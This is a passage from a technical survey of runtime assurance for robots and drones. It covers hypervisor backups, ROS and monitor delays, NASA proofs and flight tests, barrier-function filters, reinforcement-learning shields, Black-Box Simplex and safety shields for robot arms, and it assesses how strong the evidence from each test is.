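In one test, de Niz and colleagues deliberately crashed the operating system, and the hypervisor kept running the backup tasks on schedule. The first backup command came almost two periods after the last normal one, so a designer still has to allow for that gap, much as SOTER's test does. The team also connected the real mission and flight computers to a simulated drone and reported that the method prevented drone failures after temporary faults and complete crashes.

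The timer does not check the drone's state, so the default command must be safe in every state that the monitor permits. A multicopter can hover, but a fixed-wing aircraft has no equally simple default. Guaranteeing that every deadline is met becomes harder as the workload grows. In calculations on randomly generated workloads, the share that could be guaranteed to meet every deadline fell to zero at about 115 tasks.

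In a related approach, Farrukh and West's *FlyOS* runs a quadcopter's flight control in a real-time operating system alongside Linux on the same computer. If the flight controller fails, a hypervisor switches to another one within a bounded time.

These projects make the developers' explanation plausible, but none of them repeated SOTER's experiment. Even a repeat with no crashes in 104 hours would show only, with 95 percent confidence, that crashes happen less often than about once every 35 hours.

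### Delays from the robot's messages and from the monitor

A real-time operating system controls only part of the delay, because commands also pass through software such as ROS. The developers of its successor, ROS 2, set out to support real-time work, but *A Survey of Real-Time Support, Analysis, and Advancements in ROS 2* (2026) reports that ROS 2's scheduling matched no method that real-time specialists had studied. Researchers have since developed ways to calculate its delays and built more predictable schedulers.

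A monitor can also add delay. In *ROSMonitoring in Action*, Paltrinieri and Ferrando (2026) present a monitor for long-running tasks in ROS 2, such as driving to a location. For example, it lets a simulated robot drive only while its arm is in a safe position. The monitor holds each message until a separate program approves it, and all messages share one connection to that program. A check on one task can therefore delay an unrelated task. They measured the added delay only for tasks that ran one after another, when checks on different tasks do not hold each other up.

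The work also shows that blocking a message may not stop the machine. If the monitor blocks a progress report from a robot that is already driving, the robot keeps driving. The monitor has to send a separate command to cancel the task, which takes more time.

*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyzes the hazards of an aircraft with a neural-network controller. The dangers it lists also include a safety command that arrives too late because the calculation overran its time slot.

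### NASA's proofs with delay included

*A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, by Slagel, White and colleagues at NASA (2024), explicitly includes the time between checks in its proof. The proof uses the same logic as the ACAS X proofs and assumes that the monitor checks the system at least once every τ seconds. It allows the primary controller to do anything within stated limits, such as a top speed.

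The proof follows the usual inductive argument for runtime assurance, but the engineer has to show that the backup can still handle the state it receives when the monitor detects a problem up to τ seconds late.

One of their examples has two drones flying towards each other between tall buildings. If they get too close, the backup moves one of them sideways. To keep them more than D metres apart, the backup has to take over when the distance between them falls to

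D + 2V(τ + √(2D/A))

where V is the top speed and A the sideways acceleration. With D = 10 m, V = 15 m/s and A = 5 m/s², this is 73 m if the monitor checks every 0.1 s, and 100 m if it checks once a second. The proof also requires τ to be less than √(2D/A), which is 2 s here.

In another example, a drone follows a second drone and must not get too close. The team could not complete the proof until they added an upper limit on τ. They discovered this sensor requirement only through the verification.

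The proof still does not ensure that a computer meets the limit. In the model, the backup starts as soon as a check fails, so engineers would have to include in τ any delay in starting it, like the one that crashed SOTER's drone. Slagel and colleagues say they do not address the many difficulties of deploying runtime assurance in industrial systems.

### NASA's flight tests

Another NASA team flew a monitor on a drone with eight rotors. *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities* (Ancel, Moore and colleagues, 2024) describes 115 flights in Virginia between 2021 and 2023. The system only recorded what it would have done during the first 61 flights, but could send commands to the drone's commercial autopilot during the other 54.

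| Hazard | Response | Priority |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite navigation fails | Land immediately | 1 |
| Less than 200 s of flight time left in the battery | Land immediately | 1 |
| Pilot's radio link fails | Fly to an assigned landing place | 2 |
| Building or tree within 50 feet (15 m) | Hover | 3 |
| Drone could fall on people | Land immediately or fly to an assigned place, depending on the risk | 1 or 2 |

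For the last hazard, the system used wind, speed and position to predict where the drone would fall if it lost control, and estimated the chance of killing or injuring someone there. The buildings and crowds were simulated because the test range was empty. The team also fixed the wind in the calculation at a high value, so that flying over a simulated crowd was enough to trigger a response.

On one flight the system intervened four times. It ordered the drone to hover near a virtual building, and did so again shortly afterwards. Near a dense crowd, it ordered the drone to fly to its assigned landing place and ignored a simultaneous, less urgent alert about a building. Then, in a narrow gap between two buildings, it ordered an immediate landing because the risk to people below had risen further. After each of the first three orders, the pilot moved the drone on and later switched the system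 back on. After the fourth, the pilot disconnected the system, and the drone finished its route and landed under its ordinary autopilot.

After the final order, the drone began to descend over a densely populated virtual area, where a completed landing could itself have hurt people. The pilot took over within seconds, and the team did not set out to test how the autopilot performed after receiving an order. The flights therefore tested whether the system chose the response its designers intended, but not whether that response would have ended safely.

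Unlike SOTER's developers, Ancel and colleagues had no significant trouble with timing. Their system produced results at least once a second, and the autopilot carried out commands almost immediately in nearly all cases, though they caution that other computers or autopilots might not perform as well. Their task also left more room for delay than SOTER's. The system checked the distance to buildings twice a second, and a drone flying at 5 m/s covers only 2.5 m between checks, which is small compared with a 15 m margin. SOTER let its drone fly closer to the limit of what the backup could handle.

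The NASA system also had no backup controller. It could order the drone to land, hover or return, but it relied on an unverified autopilot to carry out the order. Ancel and colleagues write that a full version would need an independent, highly assured controller for when the autopilot can no longer control the drone.

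## Barrier-function filters on physical robots

NASA's monitor chose among a few commands, such as landing or hovering, and kept a wide safety margin. A barrier-function filter can work much closer to the limit. Often hundreds of times a second, it changes the primary controller's command just enough to keep a safety function h from falling below zero, so the machine can continue its task while the filter acts. Researchers have put such filters on wheeled robots, small drones, a walking robot and a heavy truck.

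Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2025), in *ORN-CBF*, tested a barrier-function filter on a ground robot that drove at a constant 1 m/s. The robot could avoid obstacles only by turning, and its tightest turn had a radius of 2 m. The filter ran 200 times a second, or once every 5 mm of travel. In ten hardware runs among randomly placed obstacles, the robot never crashed, but the barrier function h occasionally dipped slightly below zero, which the theory rules out. Derajić and colleagues attribute the dips to measurement noise and differences between the model and the robot, and credit a small buffer zone with preventing collisions.

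A neural network helped to compute h by predicting how much to subtract from the distance to the nearest obstacle to allow for the robot's limited turning. The subtracted amount could not be negative, so the filter never counted a position inside a mapped obstacle as safe, however inaccurate the network was (Derajić, 2026, *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*). But if the network subtracted too little, the filter could accept a state from which the robot could no longer turn away in time.

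### Why small errors matter

A filter that changes commands as little as possible often lets the machine travel along the boundary of the safe set. In *Barrier-Based Safety Filtering for Quadrotor Flight in Cluttered Environments Under Acceleration Limits*, Rahmadiansah (2026) simulated a four-rotor drone whose planned route ran through obstacles. Without the filter, the drone went up to 1.6 m past the safety boundary. With the filter, it did not cross the boundary, but came within 0.000 m of it in one test and 0.001 m in another.

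The boundary included a margin of 0.45 m, so the simulated drone never came close to touching anything. But the simulation used exact positions and a drone that responded to commands immediately. On a real drone, any error in its position estimate or delay in its response would use up part of that margin. The filter adds no margin itself, so the designer has to provide one.

### A truck that braked late

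The same problem appeared when Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, put a filter on a full-size heavy truck without a trailer. The truck followed another vehicle at 16 m/s (58 km/h) and received that vehicle's position, speed and acceleration by radio. The safety function h was the gap between the vehicles minus the smallest safe gap, which was 21.5 m when both drove at 16 m/s and 2 m when both stood still.

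To make the runs comparable, the team sent the truck a recording of a vehicle braking hard and measured the gap to that vehicle. The filter kept h above zero in simulation, but h consistently fell below zero on the real truck. The filter's model assumed that the truck reached the commanded acceleration at once, but the engine and brakes lagged, and the actual acceleration differed from the commanded value by up to about 4 m/s².

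A more detailed simulation had already revealed this weakness. In *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021), a simulated truck with realistic delays avoided a crash, but its h became negative. Alan and colleagues also reproduced the failure in their simple simulation by adding the acceleration error recorded on the truck. A simulation can reveal this kind of failure only if it includes effects that the filter's model leaves out.

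The remedy was a robust filter that brakes harder as the margin shrinks. With both vehicles at 16 m/s, the formula that Alan and colleagues used comes to:

extra braking = 1.58 / (ε₀ · e^(λh))

The designer chooses ε₀ and λ. With ε₀ = 0.5 and λ = 0.4, the robust filter requires 3.2 m/s² more braking than the plain one when h is zero, but only 0.4 m/s² more when h is 5 m. If λ is zero, the extra braking is the same at every distance.

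The team tried nine pairs of settings on the truck, with three runs each. Five pairs kept h above zero. All nine made the truck follow at a longer distance than intended, even when the vehicle ahead was not braking. The intended gap at 16 m/s was 25 m. The five pairs that worked added between 4.3 and 25.4 m to it, and the four that failed added between 2.2 and 3.5 m.

The robust filter's guarantee is weaker than the original one. It ensures only that h stays above a negative number, which ranged from −3.8 m to −253 m across the nine settings. The smallest safe gap at a standstill is 2 m, so an h of −3.8 m there would mean that the vehicles had collided. The truck did much better than guaranteed, so the evidence that it keeps a safe distance comes from the test runs, not the proof.

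Even this weaker guarantee depends on an estimate of the largest acceleration error. Alan and colleagues measured the error in their braking tests and rounded it up to 4.5 m/s². A loaded trailer or a wet road could produce a larger error.

### How much caution costs

Small modelling errors can remove almost all of a filter's benefit. In *Readiness Barrier Functions*, Silano (2026) simulated drones with more rotors than they need to fly. These drones can produce the same thrust with many combinations of rotor speeds, but some combinations leave them unable to change thrust quickly. Here, h measures how much of the ability to change thrust quickly remains.

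Silano varied the torque and drag of the motors by up to 10 percent from the values in the filter's model. With the plain filter, h fell below zero on 46 percent of 50 simulated drones, compared with 48 percent for an ordinary controller without a filter.

A robust version, which assumed the worst motors in the range, had no violations on 150 simulated drones with errors of up to 10, 20 or 30 percent. But the range of rapid thrust changes that it guaranteed shrank to 44 percent of its original volume when it allowed for 10 percent error, and to 7 percent when it allowed for 30 percent.

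A safety margin can also cause a failure. In a more detailed simulation, Silano applied a twisting force, such as a hanging load might produce, to a 1.8 kg drone. The robust filter held back 15 percent of the motors' torque in case they were weaker than expected. The remaining torque was too little to resist the twist, and the drone lost control of its attitude in four of five runs. With the plain filter, which held back no torque, the drone withstood the same force.

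### Noise and chatter

Measurement noise makes h jump, and when the robot is near the boundary, the filter passes these jumps on to the motors. *The Space-Time Transform* (2026) warns that this chatter can wear out gearboxes, overheat components and make a robot's structure vibrate.

In the paper's simulations, smoothing the measurements before they reached the filter eliminated the chatter but made every run unsafe. On average, the machine went 176 m past the boundary.

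The filter failed because it chooses a command by calculating the command's immediate effect on h and h's rates of change. With a separate smoothing stage, a new command has no immediate effect on the smoothed value, so the command does not appear in the safety condition and the filter has nothing to adjust. The same problem arose in the car example with the plain distance as h. *The Space-Time Transform* proposes building the smoothing into the safety function so that the filter takes it into account.

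Chatter can occur even without noise, because a computer updates its commands at intervals, while the usual proof assumes continuous adjustment. For many safety functions, the command has no immediate effect on h in some states. Near those states the effect is tiny, so the filter needs a very large command to satisfy the condition. The machine follows this command until the next update, when the filter may have to reverse it.

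*Practical Considerations for Discrete-Time Implementations...* (2024) tested two remedies on a real quadrotor. Reshaping the safe set let the drone pass close to the troublesome states and then hover without chatter. A different safety function, chosen to avoid such states, also prevented chatter but excluded a large part of the original safe set. The drone briefly left the new set, possibly because the model was inaccurate or the updates were too far apart.

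A follow-up, *Preventing Inactive CBF Safety Filters Caused by Invalid Relative Degree Assumptions* (2024), combines several safety functions so that the filter always has one it can influence. It also calculates the longest safe interval between updates. In simulation and on a real quadrotor, this reduced chatter and violations.

### Delay

Very small drones, such as the 27 g Crazyflie popular in research, are especially prone to delay and modelling errors. Gusts and motor vibrations affect them strongly, and standard simulators often fail to capture these effects (Zango and Lan, 2026, *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale*). The drones also have very little computing power. Derajić and colleagues flew their learned filter on a Crazyflie as well, but ran the software on a separate computer.

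Mandaokar and Rinner (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Acceleration Control Barrier Filter for Efficient UAV Obstacle Avoidance*, did the same with a filter for a drone that had to dodge thrown objects and another drone. In simulation, the filter issued its first avoidance command 1.4 ms after detecting a threat. In the hardware tests, this took between 41 and 79 ms on average, depending on the experiment. Mandaokar and Rinner attribute the longer delay to communication delays, cautious settings and weak batteries. An object approaching at 3.1 m/s covers 4 mm in 1.4 ms, but 19 cm in 60 ms, which is almost the combined radius of the drone and the object (20 cm).

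The filter allowed for this by adding a margin to the combined radius. The margin included the distance the drone could travel at top speed during the delay and an allowance for the obstacle's acceleration. The software estimated this acceleration during the flight and kept the highest value so far, so the allowance could only grow. The drone avoided every obstacle in 15 flights. The smallest distance between the drone and an obstacle was 0.201 m, 1 mm more than the combined radius.

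A proof can account for delay, but the result may be too cautious to be useful. Silano calculated that the thrust filter is guaranteed to tolerate a delay of 0.63 ms. Typical motor electronics take 1 to 10 ms, so the guarantee would not cover an ordinary drone. In detailed simulations, the filter worked with delays of up to 20 ms and first failed at 40 ms, in one of three runs, while the ordinary controller without a filter already failed at 20 ms. This comparison is based on only a few simulated runs.

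### When no command is good enough

A filter can also require more than the motors or brakes can deliver. Rahmadiansah's safety function depended only on position, and the filter limited how quickly the drone could approach an obstacle. With the same settings, and with h as the distance to the wall, the rule for the car is:

u ≤ 4(d − v)

Here u is the acceleration, d the distance to the wall and v the speed. At 20 m/s, this rule requires no braking until the car is 20 m from the wall, but the car needs 25 m to stop. About 0.13 s after reaching that point, the rule requires more braking than the 8 m/s² the brakes can give, so no permissible command is left. Even if the car then brakes as hard as it can, it hits the wall at about 10 m/s. A safety function that includes the stopping distance avoids this problem.

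Rahmadiansah varied the acceleration limit of the simulated drone on a route with three obstacles. At 0.75 m/s² or more, the filter always found a permissible command. At 0.5 m/s², it found none for about 3.5 seconds of the 22-second flight, and during that time the software reduced the original command to fit the acceleration limit. The drone went 1.415 m past the safety boundary, which exceeded the 0.45 m margin, so it would have crashed on a real course.

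This failed flight followed the planned route more closely than any of the successful flights in the comparison, because the drone did not make the necessary detours. Good tracking can therefore occur even when the filter has failed. Rahmadiansah suggests flying more slowly, activating the filter earlier or using a drone that can accelerate harder. With several obstacles, even a powerful drone may have no permissible command if avoiding one obstacle means flying into another.

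### A robot that stays safe and gets nowhere

A filter can also satisfy its rule while making the task impossible. *Winning a Won Game* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested filters on a four-legged robot that had to cross a 25 cm gap. The primary controller only walked towards the far side, so the filter had to turn the walk into a jump. The team compared three filters in 1,000 simulated attempts each, while a learned adversary pushed the robot's body from any direction with up to 30 newtons.

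| Filter's rule (simulation) | Avoided failure | Reached the far side | Crossed and stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid failure | 85.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| Reach the far side safely | 63.4% | 87.4% | 63.3% |
| Reach the far side safely and stay safe there | 86.9% | 89.7% | 86.9% |

The first filter was almost as safe as the third, but it hardly ever got the robot across. With the second, the robot got across but often fell on landing, because the filter's rule stopped applying at the far side. The filters differed mainly in the rule they enforced, which is the first of the six conditions.

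The third filter also took over the hardest part of the task. It relied on neural networks that had learned to jump, so it was no longer a small, simple monitor. Oh and colleagues note that their mathematical guarantees do not automatically apply to learned networks. About 13 percent of the simulated attempts still failed. They also show a real robot making the jump, but they do not report the number of attempts, so the demonstration shows only that the jump is possible.

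### What a few clean runs can show

Most of the hardware tests were short. If a robot fails in a share p of runs, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Ten runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 26 percent at 95 percent confidence, because 0.74¹⁰ is about 0.05.

| Test | Type | Clean runs | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan and colleagues, truck, each successful setting | Hardware | 3 of 3 | 63% |
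| Derajić and colleagues, ground robot | Hardware | 10 of 10 | 26% |
| Mandaokar and Rinner, Crazyflie | Hardware | 15 of 15 | 18% |
| Silano, robust filter, each level of motor error | Simulation | 50 of 50 | 6% |

Silano gives 7 percent for the last row, using a slightly more cautious formula. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 percent would take 299 runs without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.1 percent would take almost 3,000.

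The calculation also assumes that the test runs resemble real use. A run without a failure is weak evidence that a filter works if nothing would have gone wrong without it. Mandaokar and Rinner limited their drone's commanded acceleration to 0.8 m/s² in each direction. At that limit, a hovering drone could move only about 4 cm in the quarter of a second that a typical avoidance lasted. Some of the thrown objects passed more than half a metre away, so they would probably have missed the drone without the filter.

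Small trials are better at showing that a filter helps. On the ground robot, a planner without the filter succeeded in two of ten runs, and the filter succeeded in all ten. If the two were equally good, a difference this large in the filter's favour would occur less than once in a thousand comparisons. The best alternative method succeeded in seven of ten runs. The filter's advantage over this method is less certain, because a difference of that size would occur by chance about once in ten comparisons.

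### Thousands of experiments at the Robotarium

The Robotarium, a laboratory where researchers control small wheeled robots over the internet, has run far more experiments. Its users upload their own programs, so the operators cannot know in advance what the robots will do. The laboratory needed to protect the robots without unduly restricting what users could try (Pickem, Wang and colleagues, 2016, *Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium*).

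The Robotarium's filter keeps a minimum distance between every pair of robots. *The Robotarium* (2016) reports that the filter runs more than 30 times a second and changes a user's commands only when a collision is imminent. In one hardware demonstration, ten robots swapped places, so the filter had to keep 45 pairs apart.

The 2016 paper described the robots' behaviour as provably collision-free. By 2019, hundreds of users had run thousands of experiments, but that year Emam, Glotfelter and Egerstedt wrote in *Robust Barrier Functions for a Fully Autonomous, Remotely Accessible Swarm-Robotics Testbed* that the method still needed protection against slipping wheels and lost radio messages. They added a robust term, tested it in a long-term hardware experiment, and called it key to running the laboratory without human supervision.

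The Robotarium shows that a filter can be practical for years with many different primary controllers. Its thousands of experiments would be enough to show a very low failure rate, but only with a record of how many ended in a collision and how often a human stepped in.

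## Shields for learning agents

A shield protects a machine from an agent that is still learning, whereas the Robotarium's filter protects robots from programs written by people. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually learns to prefer the actions that earn more. It finds out that an action is harmful by trying it, which is acceptable in a video game but not when the agent controls a robot near a factory worker. A shield blocks harmful actions from the first attempt.

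### A robot, a pit and a cart

A small example shows how an algorithm computes a shield by solving a game between the agent and a coarse model of its surroundings.

Suppose a robot moves along a row of five cells. Cell 1 is a pit, and a side bay opens off cell 3. A cart moves along cells 2 to 5 but cannot enter the pit or the bay. In each turn the robot stays where it is or moves one cell, and then the cart does the same. In temporal logic, the rule is:

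G (¬pit ∧ ¬collision)

G means "always", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". Temporal logic can also express that something must eventually happen, but a shield of this kind enforces only rules whose violation occurs at a definite moment. The rule "the robot eventually reaches cell 5" has no such moment, because a robot that has not arrived after an hour might still get there.

The model contains one fact about the cart, which is that it moves at most one cell per turn. With the robot outside the pit, there are 20 combinations of positions. The algorithm first removes the four in which the robot and the cart share a cell. It then removes every combination from which the cart can force a loss. With the robot in cell 2 and the cart in cell 3, for example, the robot can fall into the pit, drive into the cart or wait for the cart to hit it. Once that combination is gone, the algorithm also removes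 the one with the cart in cell 4, because the cart can reach cell 3 before the robot escapes. After three rounds, nine combinations remain:

| Robot | Cart | Permitted moves |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 2 | Cell 5 | Right |
| Cell 3 | Cell 2 or 4 | Into the bay |
| Cell 3 | Cell 5 | Stay, or into the bay |
| Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Left |
| Bay | Cell 2, 3 or 4 | Stay |
| Bay | Cell 5 | Stay, or out to cell 3 |

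When the robot is in cell 3 and the cart is in cell 5, the shield forbids the robot from moving to cell 2, even though that would put it three cells from the cart. One more move by the cart would then trap the robot against the pit.

This shield never lets a robot in the bay reach cell 5, because the model allows the cart to block the way at any time. If engineers knew that the cart never goes left of cell 4, they could add this to the model, and the robot could use cells 2 and 3 freely. A model that omits moves the cart can make is dangerous. For example, if the cart can actually move two cells in one turn, it can hit a robot that the shield has allowed to wait in cell 3.

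In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a tank holds up to 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and 1 to 2 litres per second flow in when a valve is open. After each switch, the valve must keep its new setting for at least three seconds. The algorithm used these facts to calculate two thresholds, so the engineers did not have to supply them. The valve must not open when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since three seconds of inflow can add 6 litres. It must not close when the tank holds less than 4 litres, since three seconds of outflow can remove 3.

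### Four simulated tasks

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on the water tank, two grid worlds, a car driving around a block and the Atari submarine game *Seaquest*. In the grid worlds, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting walls or a moving opponent and without staying too long on a bomb. The submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out.

The shielded agents never broke their rules in the grid worlds, the driving task or *Seaquest*, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of its training. Shielded agents also learned faster in most tasks, though the shield didn't change the *Seaquest* scores. In the grid worlds, the agent could submit a ranked list of up to three actions, and the shield executed the first safe one. The agent learned from the rejected actions as well as the executed one.

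All this evidence comes from games and simulators, which made two of the six conditions easy to meet. The grid-world shields used an exact model. In *Seaquest*, the agent received only the screen image, but the shield read the depth and oxygen level directly from the simulator.

The claims about faster learning also need caution. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) report trying to replicate studies of safe reinforcement learning with the original code. Some studies had given the safe agents easier starting positions or better-tuned settings. When Hamilton and colleagues corrected for this, they found that almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. They do not name the studies.

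### Can the shield come off after training?

Engineers can add a shield to an agent that has finished learning, without retraining it. If they use a shield during training, they have to decide whether to give the agent a penalty for a blocked action or the reward for the action that replaced it. An agent that gets the replacement's reward has no reason to avoid unsafe choices, because the shield always replaces them with safe ones. A penalty discourages unsafe choices but does not guarantee that the agent stops making them. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore require the shield to stay on after training in both cases.

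Hamilton and colleagues tested what happens when the shield is removed. They trained 880 agents in simulation on three tasks: balancing a pendulum, docking a spacecraft in two dimensions, and docking one in three dimensions. The spacecraft started at rest 100 to 150 m from another craft and had to come within 20 m of it at less than 0.2 m/s. The speed limit during the approach fell from about 0.4 m/s at 100 m to 0.24 m/s at 20 m.

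The protection either switched to a backup controller, as in Simplex, or adjusted the command with a filter. Each version used either a safe set defined in advance or one found by simulating the backup. The team compared five ways of training:

- no protection
- no protection, with a penalty for breaking the rule
- protection without a penalty
- protection with a penalty for each intervention
- protection with altered records, which told the agent that it had chosen the backup's command itself

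They used two learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, and trained ten agents for each combination. They then tested each trained agent 100 times with protection and 100 times without. The table shows how often PPO agents docked in two dimensions for each of the two Simplex versions.

| Training | Simulated backup: on | Off | Predefined safe set: on | Off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 73% | 27% | 60% | 47% |
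| No protection, penalty | 91% | 93% | 67% | 68% |
| Protection, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 85% | 83% |
| Protection, penalty | 73% | 46% | 88% | 89% |
| Protection, altered records | 2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes come to depend on the protection. The clearest case in the table is the fall from 92 to 34 percent.

Their own results complicate their claim that such dependence can form only in agents trained under protection. Agents that had never trained with protection also did much worse without it, falling from 73 to 27 percent. Protection helps any reckless agent dock by slowing it down. Agents trained with protection did no worse after losing it than agents that had never had it, so the training had failed to teach them the caution that the penalty taught, but it had not made them worse.

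Docking rates also understate how much the agents depended on the protection. With the predefined safe set and no penalty for interventions during training, removing the protection lowered the success rate only from 85 to 83 percent. But the unprotected agents broke the speed limit on an average of 155 out of 230 steps. Agents trained with the penalty broke it on about one step in 700. The penalty worked less well with the simulated backup, where agents trained with it still broke the limit on about a third of their steps when unprotected.

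In three dimensions, agents trained with a penalty and any of three kinds of protection docked in 89 to 93 percent of tests run without the protection. The fourth kind, a filter that relied on simulating the backup, intervened at practically every step. Agents that docked in 80 percent of tests without this filter docked in only 3 percent with it.

The pendulum was easier to control. PPO agents kept it upright with or without protection, except those trained on altered records, which lost control after an average of 65 of 200 steps. Hamilton and colleagues suggest that this training kept agents from exploring alternatives near the edge of the safe set.

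They recommend Simplex with a predefined safe set for training, but the evidence is weak. Agents in the first two rows of the table trained without protection, so their results in the two "off" columns should differ only by chance. The differences are 20 and 25 percentage points, as large as many of the effects the study was designed to measure. SAC agents rarely docked at all, partly because the designers chose the rewards with PPO in mind, so the study provides little evidence about dependence in SAC agents.

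A later experiment also found that protection can help during training. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained agents to control a machine while sending commands as rarely as possible. Removing the protection and its penalty together shortened the average interval between commands by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84, depending on the task. This does not show which of the two helped, but Hamilton and colleagues' results suggest that the penalty matters more.

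### Checking the plan instead of the backup controller

A standard Simplex architecture needs a backup controller that engineers have proved safe in advance, which is difficult for machines with complicated dynamics. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes this requirement. Its monitor checks each backup plan while the machine runs, so the controller that produces the plans can be a neural network or contain errors.

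At each step, the primary controller proposes a command. The backup controller builds a plan that starts with this command and should leave the machine permanently safe. For the car approaching a wall, the plan might be to accelerate for one second and then brake to a standstill. The monitor simulates the whole plan. If it is safe, the monitor stores it and the machine carries out the first command. If it is unsafe or the calculation takes too long, the machine continues with the last plan that passed.

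Mehmood and colleagues proved that the machine stays safe whatever the two controllers do, provided the machine starts with a safe plan and the monitor accepts only safe plans. They also proved that the primary controller keeps full control if a safe plan still exists after each of its commands, the backup controller always finds one, and the monitor never rejects a safe plan. A faulty backup controller can therefore reduce performance but cannot make the machine unsafe.

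The team tested the design in two simulations. In the first, 12 robots crossed a circle to the opposite side. The monitor rejected a plan ten times, and all the robots arrived. The smallest distance between any two robots was 1.724, just above the required 1.7.

The other simulation used F-16s. The backup controller consisted of neural networks that approximate the advice table of ACAS Xu, the drone version of ACAS X. The networks give advice about one other aircraft at a time, so each F-16 followed the advice about the nearest aircraft. The monitor had to keep all aircraft at least 1,500 feet apart.

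| Aircraft | Closest approach, networks alone | Closest approach, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | Collision | 1,500.5 feet |

With four aircraft, the networks alone were safe but sent the aircraft on long detours. The monitor allowed much more direct routes. With 15, the aircraft flew in something like a roundabout, which nobody had programmed.

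These tests were run in simulation, whereas the X-62A flew with learned agents. The monitor predicted each flight with the simulator's own model, so its predictions were almost perfect. On real aircraft, it would have to check a range of possible paths. This check took about 2 milliseconds for seven robots with simple dynamics. But Mehmood and colleagues call such calculations intractable for large nonlinear systems, which include the group of 15 aircraft.

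Even without uncertainty, the check could take too long. The simulation ran 55 times faster than real time for one aircraft, so checking a one-minute plan for 15 aircraft would take about 16 seconds on one processor, and the system chose a new command every 2 seconds. Fifteen processors could do it in just over a second. If a check were late, the aircraft would safely continue with the stored plan, but the primary controller would not be flying them in the meantime.

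### Robot arms near people

The strongest physical evidence for shields comes from robot arms. *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm and Althoff, 2022) starts with a simulated arm. A learning agent chose a new target for the joints five times a second, and the shield checked the motion 250 times a second. Before each small movement, the shield made sure the arm could still stop completely before any part of a person could reach it.

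The shield's only assumption about the person was that no part of the body moves faster than 2 m/s, and it did not predict what the person would do. A joint turning at its top speed needed a little over 0.2 seconds to stop, during which the person's hand could travel more than 40 cm. The arm therefore had to slow down well before it came close to anyone.

With random targets, the unshielded agent hit the person dangerously in about 20 percent of attempts, and the shielded agent never did. Both agents reached the target in about 65 percent of attempts. In about 10 percent of the shielded attempts, the person walked into the stationary arm, which the rule permits.

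In a harder test, the person stood in the direct path to the target. The unshielded agent never learned to reach the target reliably, while the shielded agent learned to go around the person. Thumm and Althoff think the shield helped because it prevented collisions, which ended attempts early and left the agent less to learn from. The person's movements came from a single recording of someone walking to a table and using a wrench, with small random changes in position and timing.

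Close cooperation is slow if a robot arm must stop before every possible contact with a person. *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments* (Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues, 2024) presents a shield called SARA that lets the arm touch a person if the energy of the contact is below the threshold for pain or injury. The threshold depends on whether the person can move away. For a hand hit by an edged tool, it is 0.375 joules if the hand is free, but only 0.02 joules if the arm could trap the hand against a table. Energy rises with the square of speed, so the arm can move about four times as fast when the hand is free.

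On a real arm sharing a workspace with a person, SARA shield achieved 93.7 percent of the progress that the arm would have made without a shield. The older rule achieved 55.9 percent. (The figures for the unshielded arm come from simulation, because running it near a person would have been dangerous.)

Thumm and colleagues also measured the contacts with instruments instead of people. They drove the arm into a force gauge 100 times, using four tool shapes and the limits for five parts of the body. No measurement exceeded its limit. They then let the arm hit a pendulum and calculated the energy from how high it swung. This energy also stayed below the limits. At higher speeds it was far below them, which suggests that some of the energy did not reach the pendulum. The pendulum test is therefore better evidence about the energy passed to a person than about the arm's total energy.

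In these contact tests, the team gave the shield the supposed person's position, so the tests did not cover mistakes in tracking people. The guarantee also assumes that people move at no more than 1.6 m/s and do not actively push into a harmful contact. The arm followed a pick-and-place routine, so the tests show that the shield works on hardware, but not how it performs with a learned agent.

*CarryOn* (2026) combined a shield with a learned controller on a physical robot. The controller had learned to move a carrot with no obstacles present. When the team added an obstacle, the robot completed the task without touching it in all 20 attempts with the shield and in none of 20 without the shield. The comparison is weak because the controller had never learned to avoid obstacles, and with only 20 attempts, the shielded robot's failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent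 confidence.

The same shield did less well on a more varied simulated benchmark. With one of the controllers, the shield cut violations to 17.2 percent of attempts, compared with 42 percent under an earlier safety method. But the robot completed the task without a violation in only 14.8 percent of attempts, so most attempts without a violation still failed at the task. Training on safe examples did not remove the need for a shield. A controller fine-tuned on 19,664 safe demonstrations still committed violations in 52.6 percent of attempts.

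### The need for a model

Engineers often choose reinforcement learning because they lack a good model of the task, but a shield needs a model. Alshiekh and colleagues acknowledge this requirement as the main drawback of their method. They reply that if the safety of an action depends on the situation, something has to specify which actions are unsafe and when, but that a rough model is enough.

The water tank supports their reply because the hazard is much simpler than the task. The agent has to learn how the heater's energy use depends on the water level, which nobody knows in advance, while the shield needs only the limits on the flow in and out. The arm's task is similarly harder than its hazard, since its shield needs a top speed for people but no theory of how they behave.

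The reply is weaker when the hazard is as complicated as the task. A walking robot must avoid falling, for example, and a model that predicts falls has to cover much of what makes walking difficult. Tests can also hide this problem when they use environments where a model is easy to obtain. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that automatically generates the model of a grid world, which is possible because the grid world is itself a program.

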